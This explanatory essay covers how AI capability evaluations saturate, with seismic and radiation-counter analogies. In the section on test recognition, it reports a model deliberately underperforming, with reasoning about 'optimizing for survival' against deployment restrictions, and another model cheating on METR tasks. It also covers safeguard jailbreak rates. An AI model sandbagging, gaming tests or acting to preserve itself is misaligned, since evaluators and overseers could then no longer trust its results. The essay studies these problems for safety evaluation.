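An outside laboratory, Irregular, found less improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly worse on finding and exploiting flaws (72% against 75%), and about the same on evading detection. It completed none of the scenarios in a harder, multi-stage set. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* therefore presents High as a conservative choice for deployment, not a finding about the model's capabilities. The multi-stage result is evidence that the model can't automate whole attacks, but it doesn't rule out the ability to find and exploit flaws, which OpenAI's definition of High also covers.

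As well as solving puzzles, AI systems are now completing a full 32-step attack on a simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Simulated networks were supposed to be harder to saturate than puzzles. OpenAI points out that its own simulated networks have no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, so a model that succeeds on them could still fail against a well-defended company.

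Six months after the High designation, OpenAI faced the same question about its "Critical" level. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days.

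OpenAI then gathered evidence that could show Astra had the capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. While working on it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI designated the model Critical.

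These demonstrations are much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because a model that could not find unknown flaws would almost never produce two such demonstrations. They work like the rule-in test in the table above. OpenAI still had to use some judgment to generalise from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems.

However, a demonstration of this kind can't replace a rule-out test. If the experts had found nothing, Astra might still have been able to attack systems they didn't try, or to succeed with more time and better tools.

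### When a model recognises a test

Failing a rule-out test is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost always pass it, which depends on the model trying to pass. A model may recognise a test from an artificial scenario, a familiar question format or files too tidy for a real workplace. It might then behave more carefully than it does with ordinary users, or give worse answers than it could.

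If 30% of dangerous models in the earlier example recognise the new test and fail it deliberately, the probability that a model is dangerous despite failing rises from 0.6% to 8%. The probability after a pass barely changes, because a model can't easily display an ability it lacks (unless it cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks).

Some evidence suggests that models deliberately underperform. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, even when nothing in the prompt gave it a reason. In some cases, its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo described the overall rate of covert deception as low but not zero. Occasional underperformance would do little harm if evaluators counted the model's best result from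 many attempts. It would matter more if a model consistently underperformed on the tasks closest to a threshold.

When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals to answer as successes, so that a refusal can't make the model look less able. Anthropic tests versions of its models that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Both measures address refusals, but neither would reveal that a model gave a wrong answer on purpose.

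Anthropic has also tried suppressing the internal signals that appear when Opus 4.6 recognises a test. Some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common in its automated audits, while most other evaluations changed little. This suggests that recognising tests had not seriously distorted those results, though the method suppresses only the signals researchers have found and could miss others.

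A capable model can also affect a test if the developer uses it to run the test. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to repair the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this had caused a significant risk, because it had found no sign of coherent, dangerous goals in the model. But that finding also came from an evaluation, so the two assurances are not fully independent.

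Test recognition makes low scores doubtful, because a model that knows it is being tested may fail on purpose. Saturation leaves few low scores, since the model passes nearly everything. The remaining reassurance comes from hard tests that models still fail, such as Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, so evaluators most need to check whether the model was trying on those tests.

### Precautionary designation

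OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary designation, applying the safeguards for a capability threshold without evidence that the model had crossed it. The argument for doing so depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as putting needless safeguards on a safe one, a developer should add the safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1%.

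With those stakes, the saturated test in the table can't change the decision. A pass leaves the probability at 21% and a fail leaves it at 4.8%, and both are high enough to warrant safeguards. Only a fail on the new version of the test, which lowers the probability to 0.6%, would justify leaving them out. Tsunami warning centres similarly issue alerts before they know whether an earthquake has caused a tsunami.

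When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it began tightening safeguards at once, because a Critical model needs them even during development. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI found that Astra was Critical 25 days later. If it had waited for that finding, people inside the company would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

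The safeguards also do harm, including to people who defend computer systems. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors send traffic they consider high-risk to a less capable model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended. They could interrupt legitimate security work and even tasks unrelated to security, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task will stop if a customer is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface. If defenders lose a tool that would have helped them fix flaws, needless safeguards will let some attacks succeed. The ratio of 100 to 1 may then be far too high for cybersecurity, even if it is reasonable for a pandemic.

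A precautionary label is also easy to misread. OpenAI's card said the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it the first model that "hits" High. Someone who compared only the labels of GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra would not know that OpenAI had presumed the capability in February and demonstrated it in September. Developers could easily avoid this confusion by stating whether a label means that a capability was presumed or demonstrated.

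Designation also shifts the safety argument from what a model can do to how well its safeguards work, which developers must test too. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's restrictions, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would get past the model's own refusals about 59% of the time. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has further layers of monitoring, but a high score on a safeguard test can still leave a large risk.

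The precaution is easiest to justify when it takes little effort, as with Anthropic's sabotage report, or when a mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguards burden few legitimate users. It is harder to justify as a permanent policy for every new model. A developer that can't rule out a danger also has no evidence for removing the label later, so it still needs a harder test that safe models would fail.

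## Joining a harder test to the old scale

When a suite saturates, the usual fix is to build a harder one. The new suite separates the leading systems again, but its scores have no fixed relation to the old ones, so a chart of progress has to start over. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether 40% on the new suite is better than 95% on the old one. Second Thoughts points out that this also limits forecasts, because nobody can predict scores on tests that don't exist yet.

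Linking makes old and new results comparable by putting the scores of two tests on one scale. The two tests must share either items or tested systems.

### Shared items and shared systems

An evaluator can link an old suite to a harder new one through shared items, by copying 20 old items into the new suite. In a simple case, the items within each suite are equally hard, all have *a* = 1, and the zero of the ability scale is set at the old items' difficulty. If a new system solves 73% of the copied items, its ability is about 1. If it solves 27% of the new items, they are about one unit above its ability, which puts their difficulty at about 2 on the old scale. After that, a score on the new items alone gives a position on the old scale.

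The copied items have to stay secret. If the system had seen some of them in training and solved 88%, its ability would appear to be 2 and the new items would appear three units harder than the old ones. Every later system measured on the new items would then be rated one unit too high. Estimates can change even when most of the old items are kept. METR kept 155 of its 170 tasks when it lengthened its suite, and GPT-5's time horizon still rose by 55%.

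The evaluator can instead run the same systems on both suites. If a system scores 80% on the old suite and 20% on the new one, it is 1.39 units above the old suite's difficulty and 1.39 below the new suite's, so the new suite is 2.77 units harder. If a later system runs only on the new suite and scores 70%, it is 0.85 units above that suite's difficulty, or at 3.62 on the old scale. It would have scored about 97% on the old suite.

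Epoch AI's data include a real link of this kind. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a slope of 1, FrontierMath would be 2.7 units harder than OTIS Mock AIME.

A shared system is useful only if it scores in the informative range of both suites. One extra point on the old suite moves the link by 0.06 units when the system scores 80%, but by 0.70 units when it scores 98%. In the example, a system scores between 10% and 90% on both suites only if its ability falls within a band 1.62 units wide. The best systems would cross that band in about ten months if they gain two units a year, and in just over three months if they gain six. If the new suite is more than 4.39 units harder than the old one, no such band exists, and the evaluator needs a third suite of intermediate difficulty.

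Designers need the harder test ready before the old one saturates. They can still link the two tests afterwards by running older systems on the harder one, but only if developers still offer those systems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links dozens of benchmarks through AI systems that have been tested on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which treats each benchmark as a single item. As in item response theory, a system's expected score is a logistic function of the system's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark also has its own slope, which depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The method fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

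The scores don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale, because the predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else relative to it.

The dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and a system that can solve some of FrontierMath would probably get a near-perfect score on WinoGrande, so no system can link those two benchmarks directly. They have to be linked through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, each of which shares systems with the next. Errors accumulate with each link. If each link had a standard error of 0.35 units and the errors were independent, a chain of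 four links would have a standard error of 0.70.

The scale is least certain at the top, because most systems score close to zero on the newest benchmarks and many difficulty estimates fit such scores almost equally well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. The estimates can stabilize only after systems start to do well on the benchmarks.

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each system. The index applies the overlap requirement by including a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for guessing and similar effects. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index has no maximum. This is true of the scale, but a system that scored above 90% on almost everything would get no value, so the index still needs a supply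 of harder tests.

The fitted slopes also indicate how long each benchmark will be useful. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4 on Epoch AI's current scale) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports that the best systems have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the same rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

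How much weight a near-perfect score should get depends on the assumed noise. In Epoch AI's model, noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, while *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simpler version in which noise is constant. Capability estimates from a score of 95% are about five times less precise than those from a score of 50% if noise is constant, and 2.3 times less precise in Epoch AI's model. Sampling noise does shrink near the ceiling, but differences between harnesses may not.

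### Values that move

Because the fit uses all the data at once, adding a benchmark or system can shift the values of old systems whose own scores haven't changed. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table converts three values from Ho and colleagues to that scale, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compares them with values from a later Epoch AI edition.

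| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | Later edition | 90% interval, later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

No value moved by more than two points, but the gap between o1-mini and o1 grew from 2.9 points to 6.0. Some of the change may come from different settings for reasoning effort. Still, a developer who set a capability threshold as an ECI value would have to specify the edition.

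Small leads on the index deserve little weight because they can be narrower than the uncertainty in one model's score. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave an interval nearly seven points wide for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Scales built on different data can diverge further. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, Anthropic's internal version of the index shares so little data with the public one that their scores aren't directly comparable.

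The index also reduces each system to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field. A low ECI value is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous capability, such as helping with biological weapons. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which reduce this problem but draw on fewer benchmarks.

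### Order without distance

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) rejects this in *General capability*. He accepts that benchmarks can usually rank systems, but argues that nothing in the data justifies the distances between them.

Lewis's objection begins with the S-shaped (logistic) curve. Under this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% both count as one unit of capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line between floor and ceiling, the first rise would count as more than three times the second. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found that they fit the data about equally well (R² was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the straight line). He considers this a minor problem because the choice hardly changes the broad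 picture.

Lewis is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Without it, the joined scale can show only the order of the systems. The assumption matters because people design benchmarks to separate the systems of their own time, so the tests change as the systems do. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come partly from a change in what the tests measure.

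METR's time horizons accelerated at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. Lewis suspects the same distortion there, because METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones that probably separate systems more sharply. He concedes that all of this also fits a real acceleration. However, when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

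Schools have had this problem when linking tests for different ages to follow children's progress. Lewis writes that progress seems either to slow down or to speed up as children get older, depending on the linking method, and that little in the data can settle which is right.

The same AI results can show steady or accelerating progress, depending on the scale. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in hours. If hours were the true unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis thinks is absurd.

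One reply is to build a scale on which distance has a definite meaning. If every benchmark had the same slope, one unit of capability would multiply the odds of success by the same amount on every question. Lewis objects that this scale would measure exactly how well systems answer questions, not how capable they are. He is right about capability in general, but a developer may only want to know how likely a system is to complete a certain kind of attack. The odds of success on realistic versions of that attack are close to what the developer needs to know.

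Many uses of a linked scale don't depend on its distances. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another leaves every predicted score the same, as long as the benchmarks' curves change to match. The scale can therefore be judged by its predictions. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the models the two datasets shared, kept the rest for checking, and reported an R² of 0.85. This check doesn't require equal distances on the scale to represent equal differences in capability.

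This reply works for forecasts of particular scores, but not for the claim that capability itself has sped up. It also leaves a problem for safety cases, because a margin of safety is a distance, and "ten points below the threshold" has no fixed meaning if the points are arbitrary. A developer can avoid this problem by stating the margin in terms of easier tasks that the system fails, as Clymer and colleagues proposed.

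### Open problems, smaller budgets and longer scales

Some designers try to make a test so hard that systems won't reach its ceiling for years. FrontierMath Erdős takes this approach with 68 open mathematical questions. Nobody knows how hard the questions are, since no person has solved them. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some questions may be impossible to settle with current methods. Once someone publishes a proof, later systems may be trained on it, and the question can no longer test whether they can find one.

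The link to older tests is already poor. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 and two of the 68 Erdős questions. If both sets have a slope of 1, the Erdős set would be 7.2 units harder. But if Astra had missed one more Tier 4 problem and solved one more Erdős question, the gap would be 6.1 units. Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem, and with a perfect score the gap has no best estimate. All the other systems scored zero on the Erdős set, so their results don't help estimate the gap. Results from problems of intermediate difficulty would be more useful than more results on either set.

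An evaluator can also keep using an old test by limiting the resources each system gets. METR (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute limited systems to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in one evaluation because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate time horizons. Such a limit is easy to apply and lets the test distinguish between systems again, and scores remain comparable as long as every system has the same limit. But it is a bad choice for a rule-out evaluation, since an attacker can use more tokens.

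Changing the units takes even less work. The score −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, counts the "nines" of reliability. It is 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%, and it has no maximum. But the transformation adds no information, so a suite of 100 items still can't reliably distinguish those two success rates.

### METR's expenditure horizon

A score can also lack a maximum because the task has no final answer. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to do better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones, so their curves cross on a graph of improvement against money spent. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to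 under two minutes.

METR first estimated how much human work past improvements had taken. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

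METR then started six AI models from the contest's 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each model had five days and up to $10,000 to cover the cost of running it and its experiments. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only look faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a speedup of about 1.5%, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that gain.

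The dollar values depend heavily on the price of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest assumed cost. Because the estimate of human cost is so uncertain, the published dollar figures are better for comparing models under one assumption than for judging how useful any of them is.

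Comparisons over time are difficult too. If METR starts each new model from the latest record, earlier agents may already have found the easy improvements, which would make the new model look worse. If it always starts from the same old record, newer models may have learned the later improvements in training. METR found signs of this contamination when it tried an older starting point. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the runs also left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

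The expenditure horizon has no maximum value, but it too can stop working. If agents do better than people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. For that case, METR suggests comparing what a person and an agent would each spend to reach a fixed result. If a person needs $5,000 and an agent needs $500, the ratio is ten, and it can keep growing as agents get cheaper. But someone has to choose the result, and a harder one may give a different ratio.

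### Choosing or writing items for each system

An adaptive test picks each item according to how the system has done so far, as some computerised exams for people do. It needs a bank of items whose difficulties are already known. The earlier suite, with 20 items at each of five difficulties, measured a system at *b* with an error of 0.32. An ideal adaptive test would give that system only items of difficulty *b* and reach the same precision with about 40 items instead of 100. Using fewer items matters most for tasks that take days to run.

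Adaptive selection doesn't raise the ceiling, because a system that can solve the hardest items in the bank still can't be measured. It also makes raw scores useless for comparison, since every good adaptive test ends with the system solving about half its items. Comparisons therefore depend entirely on the item difficulties, which may have been estimated from older systems for which different items were hard. One faulty item distorts the result more in a test of 40 items than in a test of 100.

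AI systems could help fill the bank by writing new items, even after they have solved the old ones, because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it already knows. Few dangerous capabilities can be tested with problems like this, so somebody still has to check that each item is sound and that its answer is right. A model that writes items may also favour the kinds of problem that it and related models handle well.

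If the test writer keeps adjusting the items until the newest models fail about half of them, scores will stay near 50% however fast the models improve. Progress would then appear only in the difficulty of the items, and measuring that difficulty requires including old items or retesting old systems in every new round.

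## How earthquake scales and radiation counters fail at high readings

A scale with no maximum can stop rising even as the quantity it measures keeps growing. The first earthquake magnitude scale, which Charles Richter introduced in 1935, is an example. It uses the logarithm of the largest swing that a standard seismograph would record 100 kilometres from the earthquake, so a swing ten times as large adds one unit, and the definition sets no upper limit. But *Earthquake Magnitude* (Bormann and Saul, 2009) reports that the largest values on Richter's scale are around 7, although much larger earthquakes occur.

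### Why the readings level off

Richter's scale and several later ones use seismic waves with periods of about one second, meaning that the ground takes about a second to move back and forth once. When a small fault breaks, the break is over so quickly that the height of these waves reflects all of it. But a magnitude 6 earthquake lasts about six seconds on average, and the largest earthquakes last up to ten minutes, so the height of the waves reflects only the part of the fault that is breaking at any one moment. In a larger earthquake, more parts break one after another, so the shaking lasts longer and covers a wider area, but the highest of these waves is barely any higher.

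Seismologists say a magnitude scale saturates when its readings stop rising as earthquakes get larger. *The energy release in great earthquakes* (Kanamori, 1977) explains that this happens when the break in the fault is longer than the waves used to measure it, which are usually 5 to 50 kilometres long. Longer waves work for larger earthquakes, but any scale that uses a fixed period eventually saturates. *A Moment Magnitude Scale* (Hanks and Kanamori, 1979) and *Magnitude Types*, from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), give the levels at which the main scales saturate.

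| Scale | Period of the waves | Where readings level off |
|---|---|---|
| Richter's local magnitude | about 1 second | about 7 |
| Short-period body-wave magnitude (waves through the Earth) | about 1 second | 6.5 to 7 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency magnitude | up to about 5 seconds | somewhat above 8 |
| Surface-wave magnitude | about 20 seconds | about 8.3 |
| Moment magnitude | up to about 2,000 seconds | no limit in principle |

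### Measuring the fault instead of the peak

Kanamori avoided saturation by starting from a different quantity, the seismic moment *M*₀. USGS's *Earthquake magnitude energy release and shaking intensity* gives it as

*M*₀ = rigidity × area × slip

where rigidity is the stiffness of the rock, area is the area of fault that slipped, and slip is how far it moved.

Seismologists already had a formula linking surface-wave magnitude *M* to the energy *E* that an earthquake radiates, log₁₀ *E* = 1.5*M* + 11.8, with energy in ergs. They had used it to calculate energy from magnitude, so a saturated magnitude gave too little energy. Kanamori used it in the other direction. He estimated the energy as about 1/20,000 of the seismic moment and then solved for the magnitude. The logarithm of 20,000 is 4.3, so log₁₀ *M*₀ − 4.3 = 1.5*M* + 11.8. In the newton metres that seismologists use now, this becomes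 the moment magnitude

*M*w = ⅔ (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1)

If a fault 100 kilometres long and 50 kilometres deep slips by 4.5 metres in rock with a rigidity of 40 billion pascals, the earthquake has a moment of 9 × 10²⁰ newton metres and a magnitude of 7.9. A fault 500 by 200 kilometres that slips by 10 metres in the same rock produces an earthquake with a moment of 4 × 10²² newton metres and a magnitude of 9.0. The second fault has 20 times the area and a little over twice the slip.

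Seismologists usually estimate the moment from waves with periods much longer than the earthquake itself, because they can't go down to the fault and measure its slip directly. The whole break acts like a single push for waves that long, and the height of the waves is proportional to the total moment.

Moment magnitude agrees well with the older scales in the ranges where those still work. Hanks and Kanamori found that one formula fitted Richter magnitudes from 3 to 7 and surface-wave magnitudes from 5 to about 7.5, so seismologists could keep using old records of moderate earthquakes. But Bormann and Saul warn that no formula can reliably convert a saturated reading into an unsaturated one, which limits the use of old records of the largest earthquakes. Score conversions between AI test suites fail near the old suite's ceiling for a similar reason.

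The surface-wave magnitude scale understated the size of the 1960 Chilean earthquake, the largest recorded by instruments. Hanks and Kanamori gave 8.3 as the highest surface-wave magnitude reported by 1979. Abe and Kanamori, in *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1953 to 1977*, then recalculated the Chilean value as 8.5. The earthquake's moment magnitude is 9.5. Each additional unit of moment magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by 10^1.5, or about 32.

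The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 had a surface-wave magnitude of 8.25, a quarter of a unit below Chile's. Hanks and Kanamori put its moment magnitude at 7.7, so the Chilean earthquake's moment was about 500 times as large. The surface-wave scale ranked the two correctly but made them look almost equal.

### The Tohoku warning

On 11 March 2011, a saturated magnitude led to a tsunami forecast that was much too low. The Japan Meteorological Agency aims to issue its first tsunami warning within about three minutes, because a tsunami that starts near the coast can arrive within minutes. Its computers estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude, then search more than 100,000 stored tsunami simulations for the closest match. If the magnitude estimate is too low, the forecast wave heights will be too low.

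The agency first estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 7.9. Its staff considered that reasonable because researchers expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the region. But the agency's scale would also have given a value near 8 for a much larger earthquake, so the estimate's agreement with expectations was weak evidence that it was right.

The Japan Meteorological Agency sent its first tsunami warning at 14:49 and raised its forecasts as data came in from the sea. Its *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) gives the forecast heights for the three prefectures nearest the earthquake.

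| Forecast issued | Main evidence | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:50 | Magnitude 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | A buoy about 10 km offshore | over 10 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| 15:31 | Buoys and coastal gauges | over 10 m | over 10 m | over 10 m |

Ozaki (2011) writes in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* that the first large waves reached the coast at around 15:30. The forecast of more than 10 metres for Iwate and Fukushima therefore came as the waves were arriving. At Ofunato in Iwate, where the first forecast had been 3 metres, marks left by the water later showed that the tsunami reached up to 16 metres. The gauge there recorded only "8.0 metres or higher" because the tsunami cut off its data.

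About 20,000 people died or went missing. No one can say how many of them a better forecast would have saved, but the agency thought the low forecasts might have led some people to believe the seawalls would hold, and so to leave late. Cyranoski reported in *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* that Akira Nagai, a senior agency official, said outright that the mistake "led to a slow evacuation". The agency had also announced accurate early observations of very small waves, such as 0.2 metres, which may have led people to think the tsunami would be minor.

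### Why the better magnitude came too late

The agency knew how to calculate moment magnitude, but this normally took about 15 minutes because the method used ten minutes of wave data. When staff tried it after the earthquake, they found that the shaking had exceeded the range of most of Japan's broad-band seismometers, which record long-period waves, so the records had no usable peaks.

The two magnitudes failed for different reasons, although seismologists call both failures "saturation". The first value of 7.9 came from instruments that worked properly but measured waves too short to show the earthquake's size. Moment magnitude failed because it needed longer waves, and the nearby instruments that could record them were too sensitive for such strong shaking.

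The agency calculated a moment magnitude of 8.8 using data from seismometers overseas, which were far enough away to record the waves properly. It did this at about 15:40 according to its own report, or at 17:30 according to Ozaki. Either way, it had already raised its forecasts using sea-level data. Two days later, a further analysis raised the magnitude to 9.0.

The final estimate of the seismic moment, at magnitude 9.0, was about 45 times what a magnitude of 7.9 implies, because the magnitudes differ by 1.1 units and 10^(1.5 × 1.1) is about 45. The correction from 8.8 to 9.0 alone doubled the estimate.

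The buoy off Iwate provided the data that corrected the forecast in time. It measured the water directly at around 15:10, without relying on an estimate of the earthquake's magnitude, but it could do so only after the tsunami had reached it.

### The reform of 2013

In March 2013 the agency introduced a new warning system, in which it checks for signs that its fast magnitude estimate is too low. The first warning still goes out in about three minutes, before a more accurate estimate is available.

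One check estimates moment magnitude directly from the records of accelerometers, which can measure strong shaking. On the 2011 data, this estimate reached 8.8 within 140 seconds. A second check uses the height of long-period waves, and a third uses the size of the area that shook strongly. That area was about 700 kilometres long in 2011, compared with about 300 for a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in 2003. All three measures keep growing after the fast magnitude levels off. The 8.8 estimate is encouraging, but the agency obtained it in hindsight, from the earthquake that had prompted the reform.

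If the checks suggest an underestimate, the agency assumes a worst case, either the largest earthquake it expects in that area or a maximum magnitude it has set in advance. It says it does this because an earthquake may cut off the power, and people who receive a low first warning may never receive the correction. AI developers reason similarly when they give a model a precautionary designation because they can't rule out that it has a certain ability.

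The worst-case warning describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving heights in metres, and its headline can compare it with the 2011 tsunami. A figure such as "6 m" would suggest that the agency knows more than it does at that point, and might lead people to compare it with the height of their seawall.

When the agency does forecast heights, it now uses five classes instead of eight and announces the upper limit of the class. The first forecast for Miyagi in 2011, 6 metres, would now be announced as 10 metres. While a major warning is in force, the agency also reports observed waves of up to 1 metre only as "currently observing", so that a small first wave doesn't reassure people.

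Assuming the worst case means that some people will evacuate for tsunamis that turn out to be small, and if this happens often, they may begin to ignore the warnings. The agency limits the problem by replacing the worst case with a forecast based on measurements after about 15 minutes. To do this, it installed 80 broad-band seismometers that can record very strong shaking without going off the scale. The assumed value is therefore used only for a short, planned period, unlike most precautionary labels on AI models.

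### Why seismologists still use several magnitudes

Moment magnitude didn't replace the older scales, partly because it is slow to calculate and works poorly for small earthquakes, whose long waves are too weak to stand out from background noise. USGS therefore uses moment magnitude where it can calculate a reliable one and generally falls back on short-period scales for earthquakes too small for that. When strong shaking pushed older seismographs beyond their recording range, seismologists could still estimate magnitude from how long the shaking lasted.

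The scales also measure different things. Moment magnitude describes how much a fault moved, which matters for tsunamis. A 1992 earthquake off Nicaragua had a short-period magnitude of only 5.3, and the shaking was too weak to alert people on the coast. But its moment magnitude was 7.6, and its tsunami caused almost 200 casualties.

Damage to buildings depends more on the energy in faster shaking. Bormann and Saul describe two earthquakes in the same part of Chile in 1997 with similar moment magnitudes, 6.9 and 7.1. The first was barely felt in a few towns, while the second caused widespread damage. Their magnitudes based on radiated energy were much further apart, at 6.1 and 7.6.

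Disagreement between two scales can be useful. An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy much faster than an earthquake does, so its short-period magnitude is high relative to its surface-wave magnitude. Seismologists can tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the two magnitudes, but not from either one alone.

Keeping several scales makes it easier to confuse them. Gutenberg and Richter, who developed the early scales, hoped to combine them into one value for each earthquake. Later seismologists had to work hard to recover the original measurements from those combined values. USGS now advises people to specify the type of magnitude and the organization that calculated it. ARC-AGI-3 scores similarly need to be labeled with the harness used.

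### Radiation counters that fall back towards zero

A saturated magnitude levels off, but the reading on some radiation counters falls as the radiation gets stronger. A Geiger counter produces a pulse when it detects a particle, then can't count another for a short time while it recovers, called its dead time.

In a non-paralysable counter, particles that arrive during the dead time have no effect, so the reading rises towards a ceiling of one count per dead time. In a paralysable counter, each of these particles restarts the dead time, so the counter almost never recovers if particles arrive fast enough.

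A paralysable counter registers a particle only if no other particle arrived during the preceding dead time, τ. If particles arrive at random at a true rate *n*, the chance of such a gap is exp(−*n*τ), so the reading is

*m* = *n* · exp(−*n*τ)

The table compares the two kinds of counter for a dead time of 100 microseconds. Real counters often fall somewhere between them.

| True rate per second | *n*τ | Non-paralysable reading | Paralysable reading |
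|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 909 | 905 |
| 1,786 | 0.179 | 1,515 | 1,494 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 3,679 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 7,500 | 1,494 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 9,091 | 4.5 |

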